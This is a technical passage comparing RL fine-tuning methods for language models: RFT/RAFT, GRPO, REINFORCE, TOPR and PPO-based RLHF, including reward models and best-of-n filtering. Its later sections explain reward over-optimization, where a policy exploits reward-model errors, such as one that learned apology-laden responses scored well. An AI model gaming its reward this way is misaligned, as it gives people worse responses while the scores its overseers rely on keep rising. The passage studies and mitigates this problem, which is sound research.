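Training on failed responses can directly lower the probability of specific errors. RFT lowers the probability of wrong answers only indirectly, by raising the probability of right ones, and Pang's team found that this can also make wrong answers more likely when they share much of their text with right ones.

Suppose the policy writes two solutions of equal length that share their first 50 tokens, but only one reaches the correct answer. RFT raises the probability of every token in the correct solution, including the 50 shared ones. If training also lowers the probability of the incorrect solution with equal weight, the updates to the shared tokens cancel exactly, and only the tokens after the split change. With enough samples, RFT's updates to tokens that don't affect the pass rate would also average out, but training on both solutions cancels the updates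 to the shared tokens with a single pair.

Training on failures also changes the balance between correct answers less than training on successes does. In the four-response example, A (probability 0.10) and B (0.30) pass, while C (0.45) and D (0.15) fail. The table shows the change in $\log(\pi(B)/\pi(A))$ after one sampled response, per unit of step size, under three rules. One rule trains only on successes, with a weight of 1, and another trains only on failures, with a weight of −1. The third trains on both, weighting each response by its reward minus a baseline of 0.40.

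| Sampled response | Successes only | Failures only | Both, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.20 | 0 | −0.72 |
| B | +0.80 | 0 | +0.48 |
| C | 0 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| D | 0 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Average | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

All three rules have the same average effect. But training on a success sharply shifts the balance among correct answers toward the one the program happened to draw, while training on a failure barely changes that balance.

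Random shifts of this kind reduce variety when training repeats them, because a response that has become rarer is less likely to be sampled and trained on again. Take a prompt with two equally probable answers, both correct. Suppose that in each round the program draws four responses and the new policy reproduces their frequencies exactly. After ten rounds, the chance that two samples differ falls from 50% to about 3% on average. Real updates are far smaller, so the drift is slower. A method that compares responses with each other makes no update in this example, because both answers are correct. A single round of RFT on a large stored sample also avoids most of this drift, because it fits one fixed set of frequencies.

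### GRPO's update

GRPO builds this comparison into its update. For each prompt, the program samples a group of N responses and computes an advantage for each one from the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. If $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability at the time of sampling, training maximizes

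$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the response's length in tokens. The original method also subtracts a KL penalty, which many later versions omit.

With a pass/fail reward, the advantages depend only on how many responses in the group pass. For groups of eight, they are:

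| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

If only one of the eight responses succeeds, or only one fails, that response counts seven times as much as each of the others. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no gradient apart from any KL penalty.

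GRPO therefore learns from failures only when at least one sample in the group passes. If every sample fails, neither GRPO nor RFT learns from that prompt. If all eight pass, RFT trains on all of them and GRPO trains on none.

### Fresh samples and many prompts

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, 2025) found that training on failures adds surprisingly little when the policy keeps generating new samples. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current policy generated four responses to each of 1,024 problems.

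Their simplest method, which they call RAFT, fine-tunes the current policy on the correct responses and then samples again. It is RFT repeated many times, with a correctness check instead of the reward model that Dong's team used. A second version, RAFT++, also trains only on correct responses but adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping, because the policy changes between updates on the same batch.

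The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO finished only 0.2 and 0.8 points ahead of RAFT++, too little to establish a reliable difference, and the Qwen model did better with RAFT++ on one of the three benchmarks. Adding the ratio and clipping to RAFT improved scores more than switching from RAFT++ to GRPO did. But adding the ratio without clipping made RAFT perform worse, probably because a few very large ratios destabilized training.

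RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ policy fell much more quickly, a pattern called entropy collapse. A policy with low entropy produces four similar responses to each problem, so sampling rarely turns up a new way to solve it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps keep the policy exploring.

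Another of their experiments suggests that training on failures is not the only remedy. Their upper clipping limit was a ratio of 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, so the limit restricts increases only for less common tokens. When they raised it to 1.28 for the Llama model, entropy was more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training, even though it still trained only on successes.

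### When failures do harm

Plain REINFORCE finished with a lower score than RAFT on the Llama model, even though it used the failures that RAFT discarded. Xiong's team gave passes a reward of 1 and failures a reward of −1, without a baseline. When all four responses to a problem fail, this rule makes all four less likely without favoring any particular alternative. If the policy solves a problem one time in 20, all four responses fail 81% of the time.

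Of the changes tested on the Llama model, removing problems whose four responses were all wrong improved the training reward the most. Removing problems whose four responses were all correct helped little, and so did dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. The paper concludes that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores the all-wrong problems.

One of the paper's variants doesn't fit this conclusion well. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives zero weight to problems where every response is wrong, yet this variant did not improve the reward, and it moved the policy further from the original model. So how the variants weight the remaining responses must matter too.

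The result is also weak evidence against RFT, which never trains on all-wrong problems. It is better evidence about how to use failures. A version of REINFORCE that skipped all-wrong and all-correct problems but kept the failures in mixed groups scored 56.4 on the Qwen model and 28.5 on the Llama model, about the same as GRPO.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer may be too coarse a signal to justify making a whole response less likely. For example, a solution with nine correct steps and one error receives the same negative weight on every token.

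### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO is itself a kind of filtered fine-tuning. They start from GRPO's objective, drop the KL penalty and assume that the ratios stay within the clipping limits. All the passing responses to a prompt have the same advantage, $A^+$, and all the failing ones have the same advantage, $A^-$. At the first update, the gradient then becomes

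$$\frac{1}{N}\left[A^+\sum_{\text{passes}}\frac{\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|} + A^-\sum_{\text{failures}}\frac{\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}\right]$$

The sum over passes is supervised fine-tuning on correct responses. The sum over failures has a negative weight, so it trains the model to make incorrect responses less likely. Samineni's team replaces the two advantages with equal weights and calls the result filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

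The algebra is sound, but the name can mislead. This version has a term that lowers the probability of some responses, which ordinary supervised learning lacks, and it takes fresh samples from the current policy. The derivation shows that GRPO is close to RFT with fresh samples, a group filter and failures added, not that GRPO is equivalent to RFT on stored successes.

They also trained models with only one of the two sums, again on fresh samples. The table gives accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining three or four numbers to reach a target.

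| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 |
| Successes only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Failures only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |

Training on failures as well as successes improved accuracy slightly on GSM8K. On Countdown, it raised the larger model's accuracy by 12.3 points and lowered the smaller model's by 6.2. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding failures raised accuracy by 1.6 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 2.0 on Countdown. The effect of adding failures evidently varies with the model and the task, even when the check and the sampling stay the same.

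Training on failures alone worked on GSM8K but left both models unable to solve Countdown. Making one wrong answer less likely spreads its probability over all the other possible answers. That helps if many of those are right, but both models initially solved Countdown less than 0.1% of the time, so training probably made other wrong answers more likely.

Training on failures can also make responses longer. GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so it penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. For a failure with an advantage of −1, each token's penalty has a weight of 0.01 if the response has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under training on both successes and failures, but stayed about the same length when the model trained only on successes.

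### One draw from the original model

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) found a much larger gap between GRPO and RFT. It used a synthetic counting task in which the model takes a range of integers, applies several filters and operations, and reports one number. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

Chaudhry prepared three sets of training prompts:

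- an easy set of 100 problems;
- a mixed set of 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems;
- a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the original model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

For RFT, the original model wrote 192 responses to each prompt in a single round, and the training data included every correct response except exact duplicates. GRPO sampled eight responses at a time from the current policy over 300 steps. On the easy and mixed sets, each method used 19,200 samples. RFT also benefited from a 27-run search for good settings, while GRPO used a single published recipe.

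The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems with greedy decoding, averaged over three training runs. The original model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

One round of RFT barely changed greedy accuracy, so GRPO's lead over it is nearly as large as GRPO's gain over the original model. Three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, each sampling from the latest model, reached 70.1%.

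Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest, the original model scored 29.0% and the one-round RFT models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%. The GRPO models scored 40.7% when trained on easy prompts, 52.7% when trained on curated prompts and 58.0% when trained on mixed prompts. On easy problems, every model scored between 92% and 97%.

RFT improved accuracy on sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. But a control model rewarded only for stating a final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. RFT's gain may therefore come largely from teaching the model to finish its answers in the expected format.

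The experiment was limited to one task, one model and one set of stored samples, which the three RFT runs shared. The RFT data also had no cap on responses per prompt, so only 595 of the 7,961 responses in the mixed set came from hard prompts, although these made up a third of the prompts. A cap like the one Singh's team used might have helped.

Truncation makes some of the scores uncertain. Any response that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and GRPO's responses reached that limit more often. This put GRPO at a disadvantage on the main test. Even if every truncated RFT response had been right and every truncated GRPO response wrong, GRPO would have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of larger problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's responses, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. These GRPO runs gave all tokens equal weight instead of dividing by each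 response's length, so dividing by length can't be the only reason GRPO lengthens answers.

### Why the studies disagree

Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy on sampled answers, while Chaudhry's main figures come from greedy decoding. This difference doesn't explain their disagreement, because the gap in the counting experiment is even larger on sampled answers, where GRPO scored 76.3% and RFT scored 51.2% on the curated prompts.

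Fresh samples are the most likely explanation. Both studies that found small gaps sampled from the current policy throughout training. In the counting experiment, sampling from the latest model in three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on greedy answers and 7.3 of the 25.1 points on sampled answers, about 30% in both cases, with three refreshes compared with GRPO's 300. The greedy gain is uncertain because the three-round version also trained for more steps, and evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry did not test RFT with fresh samples at every step, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain.

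The number of prompts matters less by itself. GRPO improved considerably with the same 100 prompts, and Samineni's team found mostly small gaps with about 8,000. A small set may still hurt RFT more than GRPO, because RFT repeats the same stored solutions in every pass, while GRPO's policy generated new ones each of the roughly 24 times a prompt came up. None of these studies varied only the number of prompts.

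The shortage of solutions to hard problems in RFT's data does not seem to fully explain why GRPO gained most on those problems. Xiong's RAFT also pools its successes without balancing them by difficulty, yet it came much closer to GRPO. In the counting experiment, GRPO trained only on easy prompts still beat every one-round RFT model on hard problems.

Choosing prompts more carefully didn't help RFT either. It scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the full mixed set. Chaudhry had predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage, because the curated set contains the prompts that give GRPO a gradient. Curation removed 20 hard prompts with no success in eight attempts, but with 192 attempts the original model solved 95 of the 100 mixed prompts at least once, so the curated set excluded some rare solutions to hard problems. GRPO gained nothing from curation, which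 is less surprising because it already gets no gradient from groups of attempts that all earn the same reward. Those groups made up 61% to 70% of the total in the last 25 steps on the mixed prompts.

Training on failures probably explains part of the gap between RFT and GRPO, but the counting experiment can't show how much. RFT still trailed by 7.7 points after three rounds, but GRPO also had more refreshes, a learning rate five times as high, and 19,200 samples compared with RFT's 14,016. In cleaner comparisons, where both sides used fresh samples, the effect of including failures ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 12 and was usually near zero.

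### Failures from an older policy

Generating fresh samples takes a lot of compute, so engineers often want to learn more from the ones they have. Failures seem more useful in this setting, as long as training limits their influence. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* presents a method called TOPR, which limits a failure's influence by reducing its weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce it.

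The Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) paper compares training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on stored solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems with and without the failures. Training only on successes gave substantially lower accuracy. On GSM8K, TOPR's advantage came mainly from questions that the model otherwise solved rarely or never. The paper's explanation is that training only on successes keeps the model closer to the one that produced the samples, so engineers must sample again sooner.

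The team also varied the balance between the two kinds of response. With rewards of 1 and −1, subtracting a baseline c gives successes a weight of 1 − c and failures a weight of 1 + c. If a share p of the stored responses is correct, successes account for this share of the total weight:

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}$$

If half the responses are correct, c = 0.8 gives successes a weight of 0.2 and failures a weight of 1.8, so successes supply 10% of the total weight. Setting c = −1 gives failures no weight, which is RFT. Accuracy was highest when successes supplied about 10% to 20% of the weight and fell markedly when they supplied more than 50%, both for a dataset with 10% correct responses and for one with 50%. These shares describe the start of training, before TOPR shrinks the weight of failures.

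A sampling rule based on this result does nearly the opposite of RFT. It draws 64 solutions per problem, keeps only the first correct one, and fills the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random selection. It worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model solved few problems and every correct solution mattered.

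These gains are consistent with the near-tie between RAFT++ and GRPO. When training uses fresh samples, a policy that has changed since it produced an old success can produce a new one. It can't do this when training uses stored samples, and the failures there contain information that the successes lack.

### Losing variety and losing solutions

Training on successes can reduce the range of a model's responses in two ways. In the four-response example, a policy that always answers A still solves the problem but has lost variety among correct answers, since it never produces B. A policy that always answers C can no longer solve the problem.

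If a model still solves a problem but in fewer ways, someone who wants a single correct answer loses nothing. The lost variety can matter to users who want alternatives. It can also matter for further training, because Yuan's team found that RFT's improvement comes from different correct solutions. Pass@k can show that a model no longer solves a problem, but not that its solutions have become less varied, because it counts a problem as solved whether the correct attempts are identical or all different.

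Average accuracy can rise even when a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Chaudhry summarizes two 2025 studies that link this to whether a model trains on successes or failures. One of them, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by Zhu, Xia and colleagues, tested each separately. Reinforcing only correct samples raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@k for larger k, while penalizing only incorrect samples often matched GRPO. Both results fit the earlier table, in which failures barely change the balance between correct answers. The Countdown results suggest that relying on failures alone is risky when the model starts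 with almost no successes.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared trained models with the original ones using pass@k. They concluded that reinforcement learning on checkable problems makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. If so, GRPO has this limit even though it also trains on failed answers.

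Kruszewski and colleagues found the same pattern in their Lean experiments. The table gives scores on 200 test problems, in percent.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| Objective near reverse KL | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| Objective near forward KL | 62.0 | 88.5 |

After training with GRPO, the model proved many problems more reliably, but within 256 attempts it solved 11 fewer of the 200 problems than the original model, which had already caught up by about 16 attempts. With the objective near forward KL, the model solved only four more problems than the original within 256 attempts.

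The team also measured variety directly by calculating the entropy of the proof commands and earlier theorems that appeared in each model's 256 attempts. GRPO lowered the entropy of commands from 2.81 to 1.64 and that of theorems from 4.14 to 2.60. On one problem they examined closely, it produced the same proof 16 times. Models with more varied attempts tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. However, these measurements include failed proofs, so part of the drop in entropy may come from dropping bad approaches rather than losing good ones.

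A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. For the same reason, a higher pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. Raising the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100 would increase pass@256 from 23% to 92%, even if the model only became more likely to write a proof it could already produce. In a small test with one problem, Kruszewski's team found that the trained models' proofs were already highly probable under the original model.

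Later results suggest that the loss Yue found is avoidable when training with a correctness check, because the choice of objective and penalty affects how many rare solutions the model still produces. Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning improved pass@k over the original model in most of Tajwar's comparisons, and the objective near forward KL also improved it in Lean.

Because RFT minimizes forward KL, it should in theory preserve rare solutions better than GRPO, but Chaudhry's results show no such advantage. On 100 of the counting problems, the original model solved 98.0% within 64 attempts, the one-round RFT models solved 94.0% to 96.3%, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. These differences are too small to rank the methods, and scores this close to 100% leave little room for an advantage to appear. With eight attempts, GRPO did better on every set of prompts, solving 87.4%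 to 92.7% compared with 83.0% to 84.9% for RFT.

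## How training with a reward model differs

The experiments in the previous section all used a correctness check as the training signal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses a reward model fitted to people's judgments. A reward model can also score text that has no correct answer, such as a letter of condolence. But its score only estimates what people would prefer, and the model being trained can learn to exploit errors in that estimate.

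### From comparisons to scores

Engineers start by collecting comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some teams also ask how much better it is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but they usually keep only which response won. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that comparisons work well because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

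The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. It gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. DPO assumes the same model of human choices. The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number after the last token. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, its loss is

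$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response C a score of 1. It predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability σ(1), or 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chooses A and 1.31 if the annotator chooses C. Over many annotators, the average loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers A. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A, that difference is log(73/27), or about 1.

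The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, so no score naturally separates passing responses from failing ones. A chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, so a comparison between two wrong answers is still usable training data.

In *Lecture 2* of his post-training course, Lambert describes a variant that uses the strength of the preference. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the difference in scores, so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by more. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at scale. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which learn from correct/incorrect labels instead of comparisons and estimate the probability that a response is correct. These models are learned substitutes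 for a correctness check and don't model what people like.

### From scores to a new policy

The standard RLHF method uses the scores as rewards in PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that GRPO's clipping rule comes from. One round has five steps.

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The program subtracts a penalty, $\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the policy before RLHF.
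4. Another network, the critic, predicts the final reward from each partial response. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction at that point.
5. The program raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, within the clipping limits.

The penalty in step 3, averaged over the policy's responses, is α times the KL divergence of the current policy from the original one. PPO therefore optimizes the same KL-penalized objective as before, but with a learned reward. If α is 0.1 and a response has become ten times as probable as it was originally, the penalty subtracts 0.23 from its reward.

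The simpler alternative is best-of-n filtering. The program samples n responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the policy on it. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, because the selection is noisy with fewer. A program could instead keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts, but this favours easy prompts. In his example with five prompts and four responses to each, keeping the best five overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another. The Bradley-Terry loss is another reason to choose within each prompt, because it never compares responses to different prompts.

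Dong and colleagues compared RAFT, their version of best-of-n filtering, with PPO on dialogue prompts, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The average score on held-out prompts started at 0.77 and reached 2.29 with RAFT and 2.08 with PPO. On 100 prompts, human evaluators preferred RAFT's response 66 times and PPO's 14 times. When the PPO model had a weaker KL penalty, evaluators preferred RAFT's response by only 44 to 32. Sampling more responses had diminishing returns. In another set of runs, the score was 2.18 with n = 8, 2.25 with n = 16 and 2.33 with n = 32.

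RAFT took 5 to 7 hours, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. PPO also needs four models in memory at once (the policy, the original policy, the reward model and the critic), whereas RAFT can load its models one at a time. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the team had to train PPO with LoRA due to limited memory, while RAFT adjusted all the weights.

### Signal and use are separate choices

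A training method needs a signal and a way to use it. Rejection sampling is a way to use the signal, which can come from either correctness checks or a reward model.

| | Filter, then fine-tune | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness check | STaR, ReST-EM, Yuan's RFT | DeepSeek-R1's second stage |
| Reward model | RAFT, ReST, Llama 2 Chat | InstructGPT |

InstructGPT is the 2022 OpenAI model that established the PPO recipe. Lambert lists Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 assistant, among the systems that filtered with a reward model, along with OpenAI's WebGPT and an early Anthropic assistant. Knowing that a team used rejection sampling is therefore not enough to tell whether the training favoured correct answers or answers people preferred. A single system can also combine methods from several cells of the table, as DeepSeek-R1 did in its later stages.

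Some problems associated with RLHF also occur without a policy gradient. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on whichever of n responses a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first, then declined. Averaging the weights from before and after training balanced reward and retained abilities better than nearly all the other remedies they tried, including stopping early.

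### The four responses with a reward model

The earlier example shows how the choice of signal changes the target. Suppose a reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 2, 0.5, 1 and 0. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that annotators would choose A over B 82% of the time and C over B 62% of the time. Multiplying each original probability by $e^{r/\alpha}$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1 gives the solution to the KL-penalized problem. The table uses α = 1.

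| Response | Original | Correctness check | Score | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.28 |
| B: correct and muddled | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| C: wrong and fluent | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| D: wrong and muddled | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The reward model rewards clarity, so training makes A more probable than B, which the correctness check could never do. The share of clear or fluent responses rises from 55% to 75%, whereas with the check it falls to 25%. But the fluent wrong answer remains the most likely response, and the share of correct responses rises only from 40% to 47%.

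At α = 1, training multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by the odds that an annotator prefers the first to the second. A was originally less than a quarter as likely as C. Annotators prefer A to C by 73 to 27, which raises the ratio to 0.60, so A is still less likely than C. A weaker penalty favours A much more, giving it a probability of 0.56 at α = 0.5 and 0.97 at α = 0.2.

This works only because A has the highest score. If the reward model mistakenly gave C a score of 2.5, C's probability would be 0.80 at α = 1 and 0.98 at α = 0.2. A weaker penalty therefore raises the probability of whichever answer the reward model scores highest, even if that answer is wrong.

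Best-of-n filtering uses only the ranking, which is A, C, B, D. With four samples, it keeps A 34% of the time, C 62% and B 4%. The training data is then 38% correct, slightly less than the policy's original output. With 16 samples, A appears in 81% of groups, and the filter keeps it whenever it appears.

Best-of-n keeps C in two situations. In 13% of all groups of four, it keeps C because no sampled response is correct. A check would keep nothing from these groups, but best-of-n always keeps a response. In another 49%, the group contains B, but C has the higher score.

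If the policy writes only poor poems, training on the best of them can still improve it, while a strict pass/fail filter would leave no training data. On a mathematics problem where every answer is wrong, the same rule may train the model to write convincing mistakes. Engineers can require a minimum score, as Gulcehre's team did in ReST, though the same score may not mean the same quality on different prompts. A similar difference appears in policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which learns nothing from a group in which every response fails a correctness check. A reward model still gives those responses different scores, so GRPO makes the higher-scoring failures more likely.

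### Detail, coverage and cost

A check provides at most one bit of information per response. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, it provides only 0.29 bits on average, because failure is already the likely result. A reward model's score is more detailed. It orders all six pairs of the four responses, while the check orders only four and leaves A tied with B and C with D. However, the reward model wrongly puts C above B, a pair that the check orders correctly.

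A reward model also works on prompts without a reference answer. To test how much this matters, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with the same PPO settings, changing only the prompts and the reward signal. Each run used 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, web questions mostly about science, or open-ended chat. A rule checked the mathematics answers, and a small model checked the web questions by comparing final answers. The reward model used no reference answers.

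In the table, MATH500 and AIME are mathematics tests, and MBPP is a programming test. AlpacaEval 2 gives the share of open-ended comparisons that a language-model judge awards to the model, adjusted for response length. All figures are percentages.

| Prompts | Signal | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
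| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

On mathematics prompts, training with a reward model instead of the check led to five fewer correct answers on the 500 problems in MATH500. Even the model trained only on chat came within three problems of the one trained on mathematics with a check. The chat-trained model did worse on AIME, the hardest test, and the reward-model runs scored a few points lower on MBPP. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so better formatting doesn't explain the gains. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already capture some aspects of correctness.

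Scores on open-ended conversation depended on both the training signal and the training prompts. The reward model added 4 points with mathematics prompts and 13 with web questions, whose answers can differ in more ways than the final result. Training on a larger number of checkable questions did not close the gap. A model trained elsewhere with the same answer-comparing check, on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3%.

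These conversation scores come from a language model, which may give higher scores to the same features as the reward model does. When Yin's team used a different judge, the chat-trained model's lead over the model trained on mathematics with a correctness check fell from 31 points to 13, though the order of the models stayed the same. The study also used only PPO, so it doesn't show whether the two signals would have the same effects in filtered fine-tuning.

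Using a reward model added little to the training time. On identical mathematics prompts, a run took 3.0 hours with the reward model and 2.6 with the rule. The main expense is collecting preference data beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that good human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The data should also come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so it goes out of date. Many teams avoid this expense by using AI judgments or an existing reward model, as Yin's team did. A correctness check also takes preparation, since someone has to write the reference answers or tests.

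### Over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the responses have stopped improving by the standard that score is supposed to represent. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

In the standard demonstration, from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized policies against one reward model and evaluated them with a stronger "gold" reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that as the policy moved away from the initial policy, the score from the first reward model kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

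A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still cause this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, where the worst has a probability of 2% but the highest score. The score still correlates with quality across the original policy's responses, because the bad one is so rare. If a response with a probability of 2% scores one point more than all the others, which are tied, training raises its probability to 5% at α = 1, 75% at α = 0.2 and over 99% at α = 0.1.

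Best-of-n filtering has the same weakness. Suppose all n responses are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then too high by about 1.0 on average with 4 samples and 1.8 with 16. Sampling more responses raises this score without improving quality. If some feature of the text causes the error, fine-tuning teaches the policy to produce that feature.

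*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one such case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. It proposes updating the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal activations, so that the policy can't exploit a fixed pattern. Other approaches average several reward models, or retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Repeating the whole process helps, but *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites evidence that over-optimization persists across rounds.

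Engineers can also optimize less, by strengthening the KL penalty or stopping early. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that they must do this as well as improve the reward, because weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable score, and a better score can still fail under strong enough optimization. In the three-response example, a strong penalty keeps the bad response rare without correcting its score, and a small remaining error in its favour would still matter as α approached zero.

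### Envelope sampling

Human labels can correct a reward model before training, but only if they cover the responses it gets wrong. If a type of error appears in 1% of responses, a sample of 50 will miss it about 61% of the time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling the responses where an error could do damage after training.

Their method, envelope sampling, considers every reward function reasonably close to the current judge. Each one would lead to a different trained policy, and the envelope gives each response the highest probability it has under any of these policies. Dividing by the total gives a distribution to sample from:

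$$\rho^*(y) \propto \max_{f \text{ close to the judge}} \pi_f(y)$$

They prove that this distribution gives the best worst-case coverage of the policies that training might produce, provided the true reward and the corrected judge are both within the assumed distance of the current judge.

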